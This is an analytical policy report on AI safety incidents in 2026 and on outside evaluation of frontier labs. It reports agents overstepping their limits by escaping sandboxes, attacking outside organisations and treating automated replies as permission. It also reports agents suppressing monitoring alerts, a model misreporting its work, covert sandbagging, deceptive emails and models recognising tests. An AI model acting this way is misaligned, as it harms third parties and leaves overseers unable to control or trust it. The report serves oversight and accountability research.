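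OpenAI responded by stopping some work and restarting it under tighter controls, as it had with the long-horizon model earlier in the year. On 20 July, it shut down the service that ran its training sandboxes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, announcing the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

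| Work paused | Length | Restart conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger sandboxes, network isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 26 August | Smaller runs to check the safeguards and gather evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI, September: reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | Tests by attacking agents, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems, and no internet access for frontier training |
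| Anthropic, from 23 July: cybersecurity evaluations | Until about 31 August | Tighter containment and monitoring, and new rules for outside testers |
| Anthropic, summer: higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks | Review of the environments and stronger safeguards |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the company's response. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

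In every case the company itself decided when to stop and when to resume. OpenAI names no individual who ordered its pauses. Its technical report describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations to management and a board committee that provides oversight. But the company was still working out who should have the final say on pausing and restarting after an incident of this kind. Developers should decide this before an incident, when nobody is under pressure to resume a delayed training run.

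OpenAI noted that its summer pause did not stop all research, training or customer products. The company cleared each type of work separately, beginning with safety research, and began requiring monitoring for all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

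These conditions did not prevent another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives the date as 2 September. This is probably a misprint for 20 September, since an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October must have begun around then.

This time, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environments before it restarted training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which OpenAI says that the agents found ways out of their sandboxes and onto the live internet, and that it made repairs as a result. According to the statement, they found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from OpenAI's monitors. These tests are a stronger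 basis for restarting than a list of new controls, but a route that is harder to exploit could still exist.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that the September pause had ended, three weeks after work resumed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the patches.

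A developer could make its restart conditions easier to check by stating them as required results. The company in the weekend example might require its engineers to reproduce the escape and show that the repair blocks it. It might then require that people outside the research group search for another way out for an agreed period and find none, and that the stopping procedure end every job the agents had started. The first runs after the restart could use fewer agents and narrower permissions.

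### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. No court has ruled on either claim. The state alleges that OpenAI developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that the state accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

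Bonta's office calls the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents" and alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. These descriptions may not be equivalent, because an agent can escape control without attacking anyone outside the company. The state says the number is higher than OpenAI has disclosed publicly, and that the company has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents. The figure is also not directly comparable with the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI has informed, since one incident may affect several organisations.

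California wants a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). KPBS reports that the state also seeks damages. OpenAI replies that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It points to its technical report, the independent review it commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards, and says it will continue to work constructively with the attorney general.

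Nuisance and unfair-competition law are much older and broader than SB 53. The state can bring these claims without proving that any of the 80 alleged events was a critical safety incident, so the suit may let it act where SB 53's narrow reporting rules do not apply. The case could also show whether a company's public assurances about internal testing can support a deception claim.

The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that candid reports are a legal risk and publish less. But the state also complains about what OpenAI withheld, so silence would not necessarily protect them. Requiring every developer to report such incidents would reduce the advantage of saying nothing.

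## Deciding whether to release

In the incidents of 2026, the developers' own staff could stop the agents and search the logs. Once a developer releases an autonomous research system, customers start the runs, grant permissions and respond to alerts, often with less expertise. As well as testing for dangerous answers, as it would with a chatbot, the developer needs to know whether the system stays within its authorised scope for the whole run and what the system can access by default. The developer also needs to know whether customers can inspect and stop a run, and what it can still see or withdraw after release.

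### Before customers leave it running

OpenAI had to answer these questions when it launched "dots" on 29 September 2026. Dots are always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work across email, text messages and Slack, and often delegates to other agents.

OpenAI tested whether dots stay in scope by giving them sequences of related tasks in which the permitted scope often changed without the user announcing it. Moderate violations, such as carrying information into an unrelated task, occurred in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. None of the violations was severe. If every task carried the same risk, the longer sequence should have produced violations in only about 14% of samples. The difference could be noise, or the risk per task may grow as the work goes on.

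OpenAI also changed permissions partway through a task. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which the change was explicit. That is encouraging, but with only 17 episodes, the true failure rate for explicit changes could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. In other tests, OpenAI gave Astra simulated time budgets of up to a year and found little change in its behaviour. This is weak evidence about a real year of work, because Astra spent less simulated time on tasks in the one-year setting.

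Default access matters because many customers will never change it. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which tells them when to get the user's approval. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, the policy cut Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%. An agent can still fail to follow a policy, but it can't spend money from a payment account it can't access. If the company in the weekend example sold its system to a drug company, the system should start with access to one project folder and no internet access, and the customer should have to grant anything more.

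Customers' ability to inspect and stop Astra depends on how they connect to it. OpenAI's monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions while it works, and can pause or end a conversation. In ChatGPT and Codex, users can sometimes review what happened and resume. Business customers can send alerts to their own security teams. But for some API requests, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot link the requests into one trajectory or pause the work. OpenAI also warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. A developer should therefore offer long unattended runs only through connections that let it monitor the whole run and pause it.

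The developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not weights that other people have downloaded. Withdrawing a hosted model does not cancel jobs that an agent has already scheduled on a customer's computers, so customers need a list of those jobs and of every credential the agent has used.

### Illustration: a 0.01% risk per hour

Suppose the research system has a 0.01% chance of taking a serious unauthorised action in any given hour. If the hours are independent, the chance of at least one such action in a run of *t* hours is

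1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*t*

| Length of run | Chance of a serious unauthorised action | Affected runs in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.01% | 1 |
| 15.4 hours | 0.15% | 15 |
| 72 hours | 0.72% | 72 |
| 30 days | 6.9% | About 690 |
| 1 year | 58% | About 5,800 |

The second row is the median time GPT-6.2 Astra took to break into a simulated company network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Runs of this length are already realistic. For an agent that runs continuously, a harm whose risk looks negligible in an hour-long test becomes more likely than not to occur within a year.

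The risk in each hour may not be independent of the hours before it. A model can lose track of its instructions, so the third day may be riskier than the first. Serious actions may also come in bursts, because an agent that has got around one control may be more likely to try to get around the next. If they came ten at a time, the same 72 actions would affect only about seven runs, but each of those runs would be much worse. Many customers' agents could also fail at the same time if they all encountered the same broken login page.

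To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one serious action at this rate, the company would need about 30,000 hours of testing, or roughly 420 three-day runs. Estimating the rate to within about half its value would take around 150,000 hours. The 15.4-hour run above cost $168 in model use, or about $11 an hour, so 30,000 hours would cost about $330,000, plus the cost of checking the logs. A frontier developer can afford that. It could also finish the testing in an hour by running 30,000 agents at once, but it would learn nothing about how agents behave on the third day of a run.

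OpenAI's largest published test of Astra's behaviour used simulated staff tasks. The model produced only one new turn for each task, and 0.063% of those turns received a serious flag. If a long run contained 100 such turns, each with the same independent risk, about 6% of runs would receive at least one serious flag.

### Three decisions in 2026

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | Mythos-class models |
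|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release in stages, with the strongest cyber functions restricted | No release | Access restricted to selected users |
| Main concern | Misuse for cyberattacks, and unauthorised actions by the model | Poor adherence to scope and inaccurate reports to users | Dangerous capabilities |
| Who decided | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI; press accounts name no individual | Anthropic |
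| What followed | Wider access, dots, and then GPT-6.2 Astra | An investigation and more training | Newer Mythos models, and a stronger model for internal use only |

OpenAI delayed Astra's release because of the model's cyber capabilities. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that these reached the Critical level, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met that threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

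Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with its strongest cyber functions restricted. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. A programme for vetted defenders, called Daybreak Blue, was to follow. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit (code that shows a security flaw can be exploited), compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue.

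*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In December, however, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Astra had broken into AISI's hardened test network in every completed run. AISI had removed the model's safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the model a better starting position than intended. Still, the finding came three months after launch, so a developer needs to be able to tighten access when later tests show greater risk than the ones it relied on.

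The main objection to releasing Astra was that its reasoning had become harder to monitor. Transformer, an AI news publication, quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI replied that the main protection is the model's alignment, with monitoring as an extra layer. Its evidence included a test of how models respond when an automatic reviewer refuses an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra in none.

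AISI's test of Astra before release complicates that defence. The model faced difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. No real systems were involved, and the classifiers that normally block such attacks were switched off. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on out-of-scope software suppliers, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, but Astra's rate was 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure from AISI's pre-release testing, 60 of 499 runs, which fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. AISI says the main limitation is that Astra may have acted differently because it suspected a simulation.

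Differences in the models' ability may explain part of the conflict with OpenAI's results, since a weaker model can attempt an attack but fail to complete it. The tests also gave the models different opportunities to misbehave, and a model that stops when refused permission may still exploit an opening that nobody has mentioned. The drop to 2 in 500 suggests that developers should require customers to list the permitted systems before a long run starts.

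AISI also found that Astra often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated the reply as approval. A customer who is asleep on Saturday night can't answer a request for permission, so an unanswered request should leave the action blocked.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model carried on without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The press accounts don't give the required standard or the model's scores, so outsiders cannot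 tell how close the decision was.

The model had also improved at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain found it hard to balance this persistence with staying in scope. Customers want a system that repairs a crashed experiment overnight, but the same persistence can lead it to use a password it was not given. A developer that measures only completed tasks will tend to choose the model that exceeds its scope.

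OpenAI kept working on GPT-6.1 Astra after shelving its release. It planned to find the cause of the deceptive behaviour, reward better behaviour in further training and use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks later.

Anthropic's restrictions on its Mythos-class models mainly control who can use them. This is a sensible way to limit misuse, but it does little to stop a model from overstepping on its own. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in July, AISI recorded 19 attempts by models to compromise real people and organisations during its cyber tests. Mythos 5 made 17 of them, some using fake identities and deceptive emails, though AISI traced all 19 to a few connected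 behaviours. The user was a government safety institute, which would probably pass any vetting process.

### What withholding does not solve

A company that withholds a model can still use it internally, as OpenAI did with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Internal use can be very large. If a company ran 30,000 agents around the clock, each with the 0.01% hourly risk from the illustration, they would take about 72 serious unauthorised actions a day, even if no customers used the model. Some of those agents would work close to training code and model weights, which customers' agents cannot normally reach.

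Rai reports that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A lower bar for internal use makes sense when the concern is misuse, because the company knows its staff and can check what they do. That argument is much weaker for scope violations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no malicious user, and a model that misreports its work to customers may also misreport it to the researchers building its successor.

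Withholding a model also widens the gap between what the company has and what outsiders can test. AISI based its supply-chain test on earlier cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. If such cases happen only inside a company, outsiders may never learn enough to design the next test. Access shortly before a launch is a poor substitute. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, which showed signs of recognising the tests in about half of the samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour it saw was not substantial evidence either way.

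The case for withholding is still strong. Release adds thousands of users, including some who are malicious and many who will grant broad permissions and ignore alerts. It doesn't reduce the internal risk, because the company will keep using the model. Withholding can also give defenders time to repair their systems. That time may be short, since AISI expects that open-weight models could have comparable cyber abilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Giving vetted defenders early access makes better use of that time than keeping the model entirely internal.

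The best argument for releasing a model is that outsiders can then examine it, but a company can let evaluators test a model without selling it. OpenAI was therefore probably right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, given the faults it described. When a model fails a release test, the company should also review its approval of the model for internal use and decide in writing whether its own agents may keep running on it, with which permissions and until what date. It should give outside testers both the failed model and the repaired one, so that they can check whether the new training removed the fault or only taught the model to pass that test.

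## Giving outside evaluators access and independence

An outside tester needs logs, incident records and conversations with employees, which only the company can provide, to find out how often a model's fault appeared in the company's own work, whether staff noticed it, and what the agents could access at the time. Testing the failed model alongside its repaired successor won't show any of this.

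Access doesn't make an evaluator independent, though. METR worked with GPT-4 and Claude before most people could, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* denies that METR "audited" either model. METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Conversely, an evaluator may be completely free to publish but able to test only the public model.

### Access for each kind of claim

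Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means, so the researchers propose three levels of access. At the lowest, the evaluator can only send prompts and read the answers, and knows very little about how the company built the model. At the highest, the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings and has comprehensive information about it.

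The right level depends on the claim.

| Developer's claim | Minimum access | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The released model cannot help someone build a weapon | The released model with its safeguards switched off, and time to try hard | A refusal shows only that the safeguards worked |
| Our best internal model is below the threshold | That model, with the tools and computing budget that staff give it | The public model may be months behind |
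| Training did not teach the model to cheat | Checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), training data, the code that sets rewards, and records of changes made during the run | The finished model may hide what it learned |
| Our agents stay within their authorised scope | Complete logs and incident records that the evaluator can search alone | The company can pass on only the incidents it noticed |
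| Our monitors would catch a rogue agent | The monitoring code, and permission to attack it | Past catches do not reveal past misses |
| AI has not doubled our pace | Scores for every internal model, figures for computing power and staff, and interviews | Public models leave out the latest progress |
| Staff can stop an unsafe run | Records of past pauses, a live test of the stopping procedure, and private interviews | A written policy does not show what staff do at two in the morning |

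Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, outsiders may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control, which could undermine the EU, California and New York laws that depend on such claims. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in wider access, but its argument holds for several rows of the table. For example, evaluators cannot learn which behaviour a model's training rewarded just by prompting the finished model.

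Evaluators also need enough time, partly to find out what they are missing. METR and Redwood Research first planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the work took six days over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so under the original plan they would have drawn their conclusions from an incomplete record.

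An evaluator can look for gaps in a company's logs by comparing them with records the company keeps for another purpose. If the accounts show that a group of agents used 50,000 processor-hours in a week and the logs cover only 41,000, the evaluator should ask about the other 9,000.

For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, METR saw drafts with and without redactions and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Staff can point to records that an outsider wouldn't think to request, but an employee may hesitate to describe a skipped safety check while a manager is listening.

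Developers can also express less confidence in internal documents than in the published versions. Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. Readers learned this only because METR had seen both versions and could describe the difference.

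### Control over the evaluator

An evaluator's independence depends on who chooses and pays it, who can end the work, who can remove or block its findings, and whether it can tell readers that something important is missing.

Payment is the easiest of these to check. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it model access and credit for using their models, which it also uses in its own research. It relies on donations, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. Companies can still deny METR future access, even though they can't threaten its salaries.

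AI companies usually choose their own evaluators. Since April 2026, under version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic proposes. This power covers reviewers of Risk Reports, so it may not extend to evaluators who work inside the company on other questions.

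The terms for ending an assessment get less attention. In METR's assessment of four companies in early 2026, any of them could have withdrawn without public notice, and so could have avoided a bad result without needing a formal veto.

Rules on publication vary more. In the same assessment, the companies had no right to approve the industry-level report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier practice. They could still redact information, which does less damage than a veto if the evaluator can say what kind of evidence is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it. METR's October proposal also asked for timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access.

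However, a company can keep evidence out of a report without redacting anything. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February 2026 Risk Report, but the report relied heavily on internal tests and surveys that the public could not see. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A right to comment on redactions should therefore also cover evidence the company never put in the draft.

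### Illustration: three reviews and one publication

Suppose a research system has a 30% chance of containing a serious flaw. If the flaw exists, each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding it, and reviewers never raise false alarms. The company hires three reviewers, whose misses are independent, and can stop any of them from publishing or even mentioning the work.

| What readers see | Chance that the system is flawed |
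|---|---|
| One review, which the company announced in advance, finds nothing | 7.9% |
| Three reviews, all announced in advance, find nothing | 0.3% |
| The company publishes one clean review out of three and keeps quiet about the others | 17% |

If the flaw exists, the chance that at least one of three reviewers misses it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Readers who see a single clean review will think the risk is about 8% when it is more than twice that. With more reviewers to choose from, the company could bring the true figure close to the original 30% without the public review looking any different.

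Every reviewer in this example is honest and competent, so checking their reputations wouldn't help. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering trials before they begin. AI companies could announce each evaluation when it starts, with the evaluator's name, the question and a publication date.

### Redactions in METR's acceleration report

METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research shows how a redaction right can limit what an evaluator publishes, even when the evaluator has good access and reaches an unwelcome conclusion. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could publish its overall conclusions on risk, disclose that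 Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether the findings depended substantially on the redacted material.

Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed which important pieces of evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted. According to thezvi, the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that could limit further acceleration. Readers therefore know that METR found no significant bottleneck but can't see how it ruled each one out.

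Readers could largely ignore the redactions in METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, unlike those in the acceleration report. METR removed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. METR's Lucas Sato said that none of these redactions had affected the conclusions.

In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish gives two reasons for keeping the causes of the speed-up secret. He says that they are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would give other developers a roadmap. He also says Anthropic is still weighing the pros and cons.

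METR thinks the redactions force the public to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A trusted evaluator could have summarised clear evidence with little loss, but when experts disagree about what the evidence means, redacting it denies readers the chance to notice an interpretation that METR missed.

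The roadmap argument is a strong reason to withhold the causes of the speed-up. If Anthropic had found a better way to generate training problems, even a short description could help a competitor. The argument is much weaker for the size of the speed-up, because rivals can't copy a number. Yet KSL reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the speed-up. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at the time, which gave it commercial reasons for secrecy unrelated to safety.

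A company has other ways to protect a training method. It could let a second evaluator examine the same evidence, so the public would not depend on one team's reading. It could also give each redaction an expiry date, since a method secret today may be common knowledge in a year. Anthropic's redactions seem partly justified, but the company should have to explain separately why it removed causes and why it removed magnitudes.

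### The programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, three weeks before the acceleration report came out, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had joined it as embedded evaluators. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

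The exception for architecture could matter because a network's design may affect how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Evaluators therefore have a good reason to ask about architecture if they want to know whether monitors will still work on next year's models.

McCandlish says that the acceleration study was separate from this programme. The embedded team's terms give Anthropic less control, since it can require redactions only in predefined categories and can't veto publication. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But these terms might not have let METR publish the November evidence. Anthropic describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, so even a narrow category for training secrets could cover most of what METR wanted to show.

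METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. CNA reports that Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after the review. That is a reasonable way to build trust, but it gives a new evaluator a reason to avoid upsetting the company during its first review.

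OpenAI began with a smaller trial, in which one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research tested its internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. They had access to code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site, and the devices it lent them never left the building. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, more than ten weeks after the work ended. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted, though they expected more transparency in future.

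In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will run separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
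- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what it discovers.

Apollo's task is the most detailed example of matching an evaluator's access to the claims it is checking. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried to during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo gets training checkpoints, unreleased models, flagged behaviour and records of changes to training, among other evidence.

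thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish anything that relies on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo confirms it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

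The attestation rule has some merit, because an employee may be wrong or misunderstand a question. But it works least well for the most important interviews. If an engineer says that a manager told her to ignore an alert, there may be no document to confirm it, and the company has an obvious reason not to attest to it. Apollo could then report that the company refused, but not what the engineer said.

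| Arrangement | Can the company block publication? | What can it redact? | Can the evaluator say that a redaction mattered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | The parties agreed on a broad summary only | Sensitive information | Not independently |
| METR's acceleration study at Anthropic | Not the overall conclusions | Any non-public information | Yes |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | No | Narrow, predefined categories | Yes, and whether it was justified |
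| SecureBio at Anthropic | Yes | Whatever it will not approve | Only with approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Not for an unfavourable finding alone | Confidential information, including evidence | Yes |

thezvi praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI calls them a first phase and says longer embedded work will follow. The criticism is fair on the present terms. OpenAI's assessors receive what "each evaluation needs", whereas METR's staff at Anthropic can see what a colleague could see unless an exception applies. An evaluator who must request each record can easily miss one that she doesn't know exists. Still, Apollo's focused questions may produce clearer answers than a broad invitation to look around.

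### Dependence on the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer these terms from the start. The Indian Express cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, although their chief executives had promised in September that evaluators could publish independently. Anthropic replied that this was not accurate for all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. Anthropic keeps a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve full reports and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

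Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, argues that controlling access gives companies power over what evaluators report, even if nobody makes a threat. She says evaluators "know that it comes at a cost". METR and Redwood's account of their Hugging Face investigation supports her argument. They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's redactions and feedback removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their decisions on drafting, editing and redaction.

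However, an evaluator can criticise a company and keep its access, at least when the company values the evaluator's reputation. METR told readers in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic still invited METR back, and did not block its November finding that the August report understated the company's acceleration. A less famous organisation might not get the same treatment.

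A shortage of evaluators makes the problem worse. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports comments by METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, that the organization has struggled to hire enough researchers. Barnes used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. Such experience is useful because few people elsewhere know how these companies train models, but it also means that evaluators and developers often come from the same small community.

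Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He is right that six people can't read everything. If it takes 210 reviewers to read 1% of the work of 30,000 agents, six would cover about 0.03%. But they can choose what to examine, and they would learn more by planting a few hundred incidents and checking which ones the monitors catch than by reading ordinary logs for a year.

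The companies also have some reason to fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for public models, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information. The companies have discussed having employees watch embedded teams and stopping evaluators from working at two companies at once. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such ban must apply to individual staff, not the whole organisation. Secure devices are better than either measure because they protect secrets without discouraging employees from talking to evaluators or preventing comparisons between companies.

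### From invitation to obligation

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The important difference is that Anthropic invited METR in, while a bank can't choose or remove its examiners, who work for the regulator.

Illinois will go furthest towards changing this. Its law, SB 315, requires large developers there to have independent audits from 2028, rather than letting them choose. How much the audits reveal will depend on who chooses the auditor, which internal records the auditor can demand and what the public gets to read. If the requirements are weak, a company could meet them by hiring a sympathetic auditor and giving it access to documents for only a week.

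Two California bills from 2025 take different approaches. As introduced, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors for misconduct. A public register would make it harder for a discredited auditor to find new clients, but it wouldn't give auditors any access. SB 813 originally proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, who would gain some protection in lawsuits. That would reward companies for submitting to inspection without requiring it, and a certifier that depends on developers for business might be tempted to lower its standards. Companies should check the current text and status of both bills before relying on them.

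California can already enforce some promises about evaluators. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If the company in the weekend example wrote METR-style access and publication rights into its framework, California could enforce them. The White House Accord's promise of an external auditor, however, is voluntary.

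Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create their own body to set safety standards, without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027. Common standards would let readers compare one company's assessment with another's. But if the companies write the standard, choose the evaluator and control the evidence, making the final assessment independent will achieve little. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter setting out the evaluators' own minimum conditions: control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A standards body that adopted those conditions would be much more credible.

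It may be too early for formal audits. An auditor checks a company's claims against a standard, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies also don't make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. She wants the evidence itself to be public so that researchers can work out what a good standard would be.

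This is a strong objection to audits that end in a simple pass, but a weaker one to a duty to open the records, because someone has to see the evidence before anyone can develop a standard from it. Anthropic's redactions also make a standard harder to develop, since other researchers can't use the redacted data to learn how to measure acceleration.

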